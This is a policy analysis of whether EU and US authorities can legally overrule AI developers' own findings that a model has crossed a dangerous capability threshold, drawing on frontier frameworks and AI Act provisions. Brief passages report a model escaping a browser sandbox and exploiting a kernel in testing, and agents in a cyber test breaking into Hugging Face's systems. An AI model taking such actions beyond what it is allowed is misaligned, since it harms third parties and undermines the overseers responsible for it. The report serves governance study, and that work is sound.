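# Who Decides That an AI Model Has Reached a Dangerous Capability Level: Regulators' Legal Power to Overrule Developers

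## What developers decide and what an override would be

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for abilities that could help someone cause a disaster, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, have each published a policy that describes these abilities and what the company will do when a model has them. Such a policy is called a frontier framework, and the levels of ability in it are called capability thresholds. The developer decides whether its own model has reached a threshold, often shortly before release.

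Once a developer has made its determination, can a public authority require a different one, substitute its own, or restrict the model regardless? An override is an authority's finding that legally replaces the developer's. A restriction order limits a model's release or use, and an authority may be able to issue one without making any finding about capability thresholds.

As of early December 2026, authorities can sometimes restrict a model regardless of what its developer concludes, and the European Commission can place a model in a regulated class even if its provider disagrees. But neither the EU nor the United States has given any authority a general power to declare that a model has crossed a threshold in the developer's own framework and have that finding replace the developer's.

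### How a developer reaches a determination

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many hardened real-world critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

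Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have the capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, which can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert attacks on a system or laboratory studies. The committee weighs all the evidence together, including how far it trusts the tests, so no score settles the matter on its own.

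OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the committee's members and makes all final decisions, with or without the committee's advice. The board of directors can reverse those decisions. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testing is available, but nobody outside the company's governance has a vote.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

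GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the first model that OpenAI has placed at a Critical level. On 7 August, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that fell short of new security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. It would also slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical when it took these steps, and it called its assessment preliminary, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*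 (2026).

That is a little odd, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company merely could not rule this out. OpenAI has therefore treated the same doubt as a crossing for some models and as a preliminary assessment for Astra. The company was cautious in practice in August, but anyone trying to overrule its "finding" that month would first have had to work out whether it had made one.

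The finding came on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While working on that version, Astra found and used two zero-days.

The strongest evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model on 3 September. Company experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel without giving it any ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser build they were testing lacked some of the production defences, so they had Astra attack the official release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. The kernel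 attack took less than 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested Astra. The model solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI's, since the targets and conditions differed. But the threshold doesn't define how many systems count as "many" or how to test whether one is "hardened", so a less cautious company could have argued from the same evidence that Astra only reached High.

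### Where the judgment sits

The biological findings in the same card show how much a scoring rule can affect a result. OpenAI used four tests for its High threshold, and Astra passed the indicative score on three. One of the three was a set of 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, with a pass mark of 80%. Astra answered 63.33% correctly and refused many others. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, reasoning that a refusal may hide an ability, and this raised the score to 90%. On the raw figures, Astra would have passed two of the four tests.

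OpenAI's choice errs on the side of safety, and the card discloses it. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that the company still chose which mistake it would rather make and presented the result as a method.

The thresholds also rest on judgment. OpenAI introduced three new tests for Critical biological capability and acknowledged for each that setting an indicative threshold was difficult. It set provisional thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On one test, predicting how mutations change a protein's function, the threshold was 0.60 and Astra scored 0.40. If a regulator thought the threshold should be 0.35, which Astra would have exceeded, neither the regulator nor OpenAI could cite an experiment to support its figure.

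OpenAI found that Astra was below the High level for self-improvement. Part of the evidence was a test in which Astra resolved 78.05% of 41 real bugs from the company's research. Outsiders can't rerun that test without OpenAI's code.

Anthropic uses its own Responsible Scaling Policy and has been moving away from yes-or-no thresholds. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2* in a set of online notes on the system card for the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. Anthropic still assesses each new model for dangerous capabilities in a system card. It also publishes a broader Risk Report, and said in the first one that it expected to issue them every three to six months.

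Some of Anthropic's conclusions about a model rest on its conclusions about earlier models. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026), the company reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5 and showed no new worrying signs. It had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). Anyone who doubted that judgment would also have to reconsider the one on Opus 5.

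Developers can also rewrite the threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons, used to describe a model that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published terms, version 3.3 of the policy instead describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. The new wording looks harder to meet, so the same model might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

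OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules altogether, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

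### Class, finding and release

Whether a government can "overrule" a developer can be a question about the model's legal class, the factual finding about what the model can do, or the decision to release or use it.

A legal class is a category in a statute that carries duties. The important one in the EU is the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, whose provider must assess and reduce large-scale risks. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to address laws of this type, and named California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI among its targets. For legal purposes, OpenAI counts a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, whereas its *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of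 dollars in losses. A model can therefore belong to a regulated class without having crossed any threshold that its developer set.

A developer can also release a model after finding that it has reached a dangerous capability level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced both that Astra had reached Critical and that the company was releasing it. OpenAI had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough, and it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

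Anthropic, by contrast, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners for defensive security work. According to *Section 1* of the same online notes, it restricted access because of the model's cyber capabilities, although the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to.

Overriding the finding might change less than one would expect, because the developer would still control all the later steps. Suppose an authority had issued a binding finding in early August that OpenAI's Astra was Critical. Under the 2025 framework, the company should have halted further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. But OpenAI would have written that standard and judged whether Astra met it. In the actual case, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after agents in one of its cyber tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then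 continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, restarted a large training run on 28 August and declared the safeguards sufficient four days later.

### Five powers, from weakest to strongest

An authority that wants to contest a developer's decision may hold any of these powers:

1. To be told. The developer must hand over its framework, its test results or its incident reports. The authority learns what the developer concluded and has no say in it.
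2. To test. Officials, or experts working for them, examine the model themselves. They may well reach a contrary result, but that result changes nobody's legal position until some further power gives it an effect. When OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, it described its own plan and pointed to no legal duty.
3. To classify. The authority places the model in a legal class by a formal decision, a designation, and new duties follow. This is the closest existing thing to an override, though what it replaces is the developer's view of the model's legal status. The developer can go on believing that its model is below every threshold in its framework.
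4. To order changes. The authority requires particular safeguards, further testing or a correction to the developer's procedures.
5. To stop. The authority blocks or limits release or use, as the US government did to Anthropic's models with an export order in June 2026.

An authority can hold a stronger power without holding a weaker one. For example, a government might be able to block a model's export but have no right to test it, so it would have to act on whatever evidence it had. A regulator can also have access to a model without having a standard to hold it to. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce its powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections from providers of general-purpose models. Martino Lena nevertheless argued that the Commission's AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers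 still partly decide what "safe" means and when an evaluation is conclusive.

### Why a compute threshold is not a capability finding

Legislators have often avoided this difficulty by classifying models by the number of operations (FLOP) used to train them. For a standard model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and an official can check it without deciding whether a browser was hardened enough.

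The amount of computation used in training doesn't show what a model can do. OpenAI observed in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before. The framework also covers any distilled model, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. Capability also depends on how people run a model. In the browser test, Astra worked for 41 hours in total and could use up to 64 subordinate agents, and the training count includes none of that computation. Conversely, a developer can use an enormous amount of computation to train a model that stays below every capability threshold.

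OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on legal compute thresholds. OpenAI notes there that its *Preparedness Framework* does not, because it is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and reflect the company's evolving practices. A compute threshold is a proxy for deciding which models a law covers. It can trigger a developer's duty to look for dangerous capabilities, but someone still has to assess the model and report what they find.

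In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 6×10^24 operations, tests it under its own framework and places it below the framework's cyber threshold. An outside tester then gives the model better tools and more time, and places it above that threshold. Both may be honest and may have followed their methods correctly. If a law covers models based only on training operations, the tester's result may be irrelevant to whether the law covers this one. If a law holds developers to their published frameworks, much depends on whether the developer broke a commitment or only made a judgment that others dispute. An authority with a free-standing power to stop a release might not need to decide which result is right.

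## How the EU can classify a model against its provider's view

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model belongs in the systemic-risk class if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name) then has to show that it doesn't. Below that threshold, the European Commission has to show that the model belongs in the class. The Commission decides in both cases and doesn't need the provider's agreement. National governments have no vote, because the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office.

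### Two ways into the class

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, classifies a general-purpose AI model as one with systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

That definition compares a model with its rivals and does not mention any particular danger. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the definition also sets no fixed level, and the Commission expects the level to change as models improve and risks evolve. A model that was among the most advanced in 2024 could be well below the level by 2026, even if it had lost none of its abilities.

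Article 51 calls for this comparison to use "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, which the European Commission is meant to specify by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. It had not done so when it issued the guidelines in July 2025, so in practice classification depended almost entirely on the presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. In *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the rules applied, the Commission put the cost of training at that scale at tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies developing such models.

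A model automatically enters the class as soon as it meets the condition. Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model and its hardware secure. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

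### Notice before the model exists

*Article 52*, in the same European Commission text, gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the Commission's guidelines call for an estimate before the main run begins. A developer planning a run of 2.3×10^25 operations already knows that it will cross the threshold, so its two weeks start before there is a model to test.

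In the notice, the provider must give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explain how it calculated the estimate. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission, but it should keep counting operations throughout the model's life, because the Commission treats later training by the same company as part of the same model.

If a model meets the condition for systemic risk and its provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, even if the Commission designates it later.

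### The provider's rebuttal

A provider that disagrees with the presumption can send its arguments with the notice. Under Article 52, it must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The European Commission places the burden of producing evidence on the provider.

The obvious argument is that the model isn't very capable. The provider may have used a lot of computation on poor data or an inefficient method and ended up behind the leaders. To show this, it should supply benchmark results. If the model is still in training, it should supply forecasts of those results, for example from a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from the performance of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and techniques, and the tools the model is likely to use. The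 Commission then weighs how far training exceeded 10^25 operations, so a provider at 1.1×10^25 would presumably have an easier time than one at 10^26.

To rebut the presumption, Article 52 requires a provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments". The Commission's guidelines require arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which sounds stricter. A provider with decent but disputable benchmark results might therefore meet the wording of the Act but fail the Commission's test. That provider could challenge the test in court, because the guidelines don't bind providers and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

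Alternatively, the provider can admit that its model is among the most advanced but argue that it poses no systemic risk. It can't rely on its safeguards to show this, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk, and the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. That view makes sense, since if safeguards could take a model out of the class, its provider would no longer have the duty to maintain them. But it leaves the provider with very little to argue. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and if safeguards don't count, it is hard to think of a "specific characteristic" that would make such a model harmless.

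For example, the safeguards OpenAI relied on to release GPT-6 Astra could not take a model out of the EU class, though they would help the provider meet its duties there.

Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft of the decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission must also give reasons, whichever way it decides. A rejection leaves the model's existing status in place. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and delay is worse for the provider than for the Commission because submitting arguments doesn't suspend any of the provider's duties.

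If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the model leaves the class when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it emerges that the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision and reject the arguments. It can also designate the model later on other grounds.

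### Designation without the presumption

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, and for this Article 52 sets no minimum amount of computation. The Commission has to take account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Three of them, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, measure the scale of the model and its training. The Annex as adopted in 2024 has seven in all:

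- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computation used in training, measured directly or estimated from things like cost, time and energy;
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use;
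- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex does not weight the criteria or set a pass mark. The Act's preamble, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, calls for "an overall assessment" of them. A strong result on a capability test would count in favour of designation, but the Commission could weigh it against a small user base or modest scale. It could also designate a model of fairly ordinary ability because a great many businesses depend on it, since Article 51 accepts equivalent impact as an alternative to equivalent capability. The European Commission explained in its questions and answers that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software and tools that people build around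 a model).

On this route, the Commission must collect the evidence and give reasons that would survive a court challenge, because the model is not presumed to belong to the class. The threshold of 10,000 business users helps the Commission a little, but only on the criterion of reach. The new duties start only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision.

The procedure for designating a model against its provider's view is not very detailed. In July 2026, the Commission adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which sets detailed rules for evaluating models and for proceedings that could lead to fines. It gives a provider facing a fine at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings in writing. The regulation's stated scope doesn't include designation. A provider facing designation still has the general right to be heard, but this regulation doesn't guarantee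 it a specific number of days to respond.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

Evidence for a designation may come from the AI Act's scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed for renewable two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission's page on the panel, and their fields include capability evaluation, offensive cyber risks and the measurement of computation.

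*Article 90*, also in the European Commission's online text, lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51. Suspicion is a low bar, but the panel has to describe the facts and give its reasons. An alert also needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of 60, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

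An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to act. After informing the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives, the Commission may use its investigative powers to assess the matter and then decide whether to designate the model. Ignoring an alert would still be awkward, because it would be a reasoned warning from experts the Commission itself had chosen.

Articles 51 and 52 don't quite match. Article 52 connects designation only with the panel's alerts about a concrete risk. It doesn't mention alerts that a model meets the conditions in Article 51, although these sound like the more natural basis for classifying it. Article 51 refers to the panel's alerts without distinguishing between the two types. The mismatch probably doesn't matter much, because the Commission can read either type of alert and then designate the model on its own initiative.

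### Asking again and going to court

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII once six months have passed. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The provider could point out that newer models are now far more capable than its own, or that it has lost most of its users. It can't simply repeat that the original decision was wrong. The burden is now on the provider, and under Article 52 the Commission must take the request into account but "may decide" whether to reassess at all. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

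A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to go to court. Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives a company two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision addressed to it, and either side can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 278 of the same treaty, the decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it, so the provider would normally have to comply in the meantime.

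EU judges generally allow the Commission some latitude in complex technical assessments. They check for factual inaccuracies, incoherent reasoning and manifest errors, but don't usually redo the assessment. This would favour the Commission in a close dispute over benchmarks. The judges would have more freedom to disagree with the Commission on a purely legal question, such as whether it may demand that a rebuttal "manifestly" undermine the presumption.

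No court is known to have ruled on any of this. As of early December 2026, the Commission is not known to have designated a model over its provider's objection or rejected a rebuttal, and the panel is not known to have issued a qualified alert. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, but the Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions no alert. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 29 August. The requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluations, copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

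The lack of public reports is weak evidence that no dispute has occurred. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, subject to trade secrets, but it doesn't require the Commission to publish rebuttals or its answers to them, so a dispute could end in private. The largest developers may also have seen little point in starting one, because a company that has already organised itself around the duties, as OpenAI has with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, gains less by contesting them.

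### A model trained with 6×10^24 operations

The presumption matters a great deal for the hypothetical model from the previous section, where the developer and an outside tester disagree about whether the model crosses the developer's cyber threshold.

The model was trained with 6×10^24 operations, 60 times the amount at which the Commission normally treats a text-generating model as general-purpose, so the basic duties on documentation and copyright apply. But this is only 60% of the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, so the model is not presumed to have high-impact capabilities and the developer does not have to give notice. More than another 4×10^24 operations of training would trigger the presumption, and the developer would have to give notice as soon as it knew that the total would pass the threshold.

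Strictly speaking, the model could already be classified as having systemic risk. Article 51 sets no minimum computation for high-impact capabilities, so a model that matches the most advanced ones qualifies at any size. But without the presumption, someone would have to prove the match, and the Commission's guidelines identify no event that would trigger the developer's duty to notify. Article 52 also lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic risks if nobody has notified the Commission about it. Read literally, that could cover this model, but the guidelines describe the power more narrowly, as a response to providers that broke their duty to notify. In practice, the Commission would therefore need to use Annex XIII to designate the model.

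The EU would first have to hear about the model. The tester could write to the AI Office or to members of the scientific panel. An employee could use the whistleblower tool the Commission has launched, and a company building products on the model could report suspected violations through a separate channel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* mentions both the tool and the channel.

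The tester's result would then be evidence about the model's capabilities, its autonomy and the tools it can use. Annex XIII covers the tools a model has access to, so an objection from the developer that few users have such tools looks weak, and the Commission's remark about scaffolding weakens it further. The developer could better argue that crossing one company's cyber threshold doesn't make a model equivalent to the most advanced models in the world. If the hypothetical developer's threshold resembles OpenAI's High level, which GPT-5.6 Sol reached before Astra, the tester may have shown only that the model has reached a level that the most advanced models have since passed.

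If the model has many business users, the Commission might do better to rely on its impact. The Commission could also change the rules through delegated acts. Article 51 lets it adjust the computation threshold or add benchmarks when technology makes this necessary, and Article 52 lets it revise the Annex XIII criteria. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act. A pool of experts convened by the Commission's research service has written reports on computation thresholds and other ways to categorise models (European Commission, 2025).

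If a delegated act lowered the threshold to 5×10^24, the hypothetical model would fall under the presumption. Although the model itself would not have changed, the developer would now have to notify the Commission and bear the burden of proving that its model was not among the most advanced. A delegated act would also apply to every provider with a model above the new threshold, so it is a clumsy way to settle a dispute about one model. The threshold was still 10^25 in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

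### What the class leaves open

If the Commission designates the model, the developer takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider, whether or not it agrees. The designation does not change the developer's own determination that the model is below its cyber threshold, or any decisions the company based on that determination. The Commission does not need to say whether the model crossed that threshold, and it might base its decision mostly on the number of users.

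The same goes for biological and autonomy thresholds. A model can reach one regardless of how good other models are, but its place in the EU class depends on how it compares with them. If none of the leading models could give serious help with a biological weapon, a new model that equalled them would belong to the class without having crossed a biological threshold. An older model that could give such help might no longer count as one of the most advanced because others had overtaken it, though it would be no safer than before. The Commission could still try to designate it for its impact.

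A developer's finding and the Commission's can still influence each other. If a developer announces that its model has reached a Critical level, it will struggle to argue that the same model is unexceptional. If the Commission relies on an outside tester's results that the developer rejected, it will give them official weight in its written reasons. The developer may then find its original view hard to defend to customers or its board. However, the designation by itself does not legally require the developer to announce a different finding under its own framework.

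The developer also carries out the risk assessment that the class requires, at least to begin with, though under the Commission's supervision.

### When a provider says that its system is not high-risk

Another part of the AI Act gives authorities a more direct power to reject a provider's assessment. It covers AI systems (finished products or services, which may contain a general-purpose model) used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement, which the Act normally treats as high-risk. As adopted in 2024, Article 6 lets a provider decide that its system is an exception because it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document this assessment before putting the system on the market.

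Under Article 80 of the 2024 text, the national market surveillance authority must evaluate a provider's classification of a system as not high-risk if it has sufficient reason to think the system is high-risk. If it concludes that the provider was wrong, it must require the provider to make the system comply with the high-risk rules. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules can also be fined. Mondaq notes that the AI Office has the oversight role for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot.

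This is closer to an override than anything in Articles 51 and 52. The provider makes a written finding, the authority examines it, and the authority's conclusion prevails. But the finding is about what the system is for. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the decisive factor is the system's intended purpose, and human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class. If an employer screened job applicants with a product built on the hypothetical model, an authority could reclassify the product, but the model's ability to attack computer networks would not affect that decision.

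The power also has little practical use yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements and the classification rules in Article 6. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), both will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

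## How the EU can test, correct or withdraw a model

The provider of a model in the EU's systemic-risk class first judges how much risk the model poses, and the European Commission can check that judgment. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and request new safeguards or a withdrawal, and it can fine a provider that refuses. The AI Act does not let the Commission declare that a model has reached a level in the provider's own framework, but the Commission can sometimes make the provider act as if the model had.

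### Risk tiers and the provider's decision

Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it gives no method for measuring a risk and no limit above which a risk is too high. Providers can look to a code of practice for both. They may rely on one to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard (an official technical standard for meeting the law), according to activeMind.legal's copy of the provision, *Article 55*.

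The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable "risk tiers" for their models' systemic risks. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies choose whether to sign it. Each tier is a level of capability, which the signatory can combine with other measures, such as the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The model must not yet have reached at least one of the tiers. A company may use other criteria instead of capability for some risks, but not for the four that the Code specifies for every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

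The tiers work much like the capability thresholds in a frontier framework. The signatory explains in advance how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must add a safety margin, partly in case its tests miss some of what the model can do. If it finds the risks acceptable, it may go ahead with development, release or use. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or recall the model, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess it again.

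The signatory makes each of these decisions itself, and the Code does not require it to give governments any influence. The signatory's framework only has to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outside input affects the decision to proceed, so it could presumably state that governments have no role.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk to accept but must set the level beforehand, so they can't loosen it when a release is near. This constrains providers, but not very tightly. A signatory has to confirm its framework at least two weeks before release, and it can update the framework later if it records how and why. It must give the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days. A provider could still make a tier harder to reach by rewriting it, as Anthropic seems to have done with its CB-2 threshold,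 but the AI Office would see the change and the company's reason for it.

The signatory also writes a Model Report, which has to reach the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, sets out what the report must contain:

- a detailed justification for finding the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
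- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests;
- at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any.

The provider generally has to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models every six months. The AI Office therefore learns a lot about how the provider reached its decision. But it may not receive the report until the day of release, and the Code gives it no waiting period in which to object.

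The Code is more prescriptive about who inside the company answers for risk. It requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, explains how to read these rules and includes a checklist for companies. A company could properly staff all four roles and still reach a conclusion that the AI Office thinks is wrong.

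### What changes for a provider that hasn't signed

The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU code of practice. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign, as Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

A provider that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but the Act requires it to show that it has other adequate means of complying, which the Commission assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that such a provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warned that the provider might face more requests for information and for access to its models. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies outside the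 Code would not get the legal certainty that signatories get.

The European Commission's text of the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a signatory that follows the Code to the letter may still have to defend its risk assessment. Martino Lena, whose criticism of the AI Office's position appeared earlier, describes signing as creating a presumption of compliance. That seems to overstate its effect, since the Act uses the word "presumption" for harmonised standards. Bertuzzi reported an expectation that signatories would face less scrutiny and smaller fines, which would be useful but is not guaranteed.

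A non-signatory doesn't have to define risk tiers. If it defines none, the Commission would have to judge its safeguards directly against the duty to assess and mitigate risk. So refusing to sign might leave a company more exposed to the Commission's own view of what is adequate.

The Commission might try to extend the Code. Under Article 56, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it can approve a code and give it "general validity" in the EU. This probably wouldn't force Meta to adopt the Code's tiers, because Article 55 lets providers comply by other adequate means even when an approved code exists.

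### Requests for information

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues," which it has held with providers since August 2025 to discuss how they assess and reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can use its formal powers when the dialogues aren't sufficient.

The European Commission's easiest formal power to use is in *Article 91*, which lets it request the documents that the provider already has to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. It doesn't have to suspect a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel gives good reasons and needs the information for its work.

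A request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider beforehand.

In a dispute over a tier, this power would let the Commission check the data behind the provider's reported result. For instance, an official with the raw answers could rescore a test like the one on which OpenAI counted Astra's refusals as successes. But the official's score would have no legal effect by itself, and the provider's finding would stand.

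### The Commission's own tests

The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself on two grounds, after consulting the AI Board. The Office can test any general-purpose model to check whether its provider is complying, but only if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also test a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without a suspected breach or an earlier request for documents. The Act mentions an alert from the scientific panel as a typical reason for this second kind of test, but doesn't require one.

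The European Commission can request access through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, it may also ask for the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), for the infrastructure that runs the model, and to inspect and change the state of the system during a test. The provider may have to give the evaluators every level of access that its own employees have, and must not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

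The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company in a dispute with the Commission could watch the tests and learn which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for.

The Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" seems broad enough to cover weights. A provider might object that the Act itself mentions source code but not weights, though source code is only an example.

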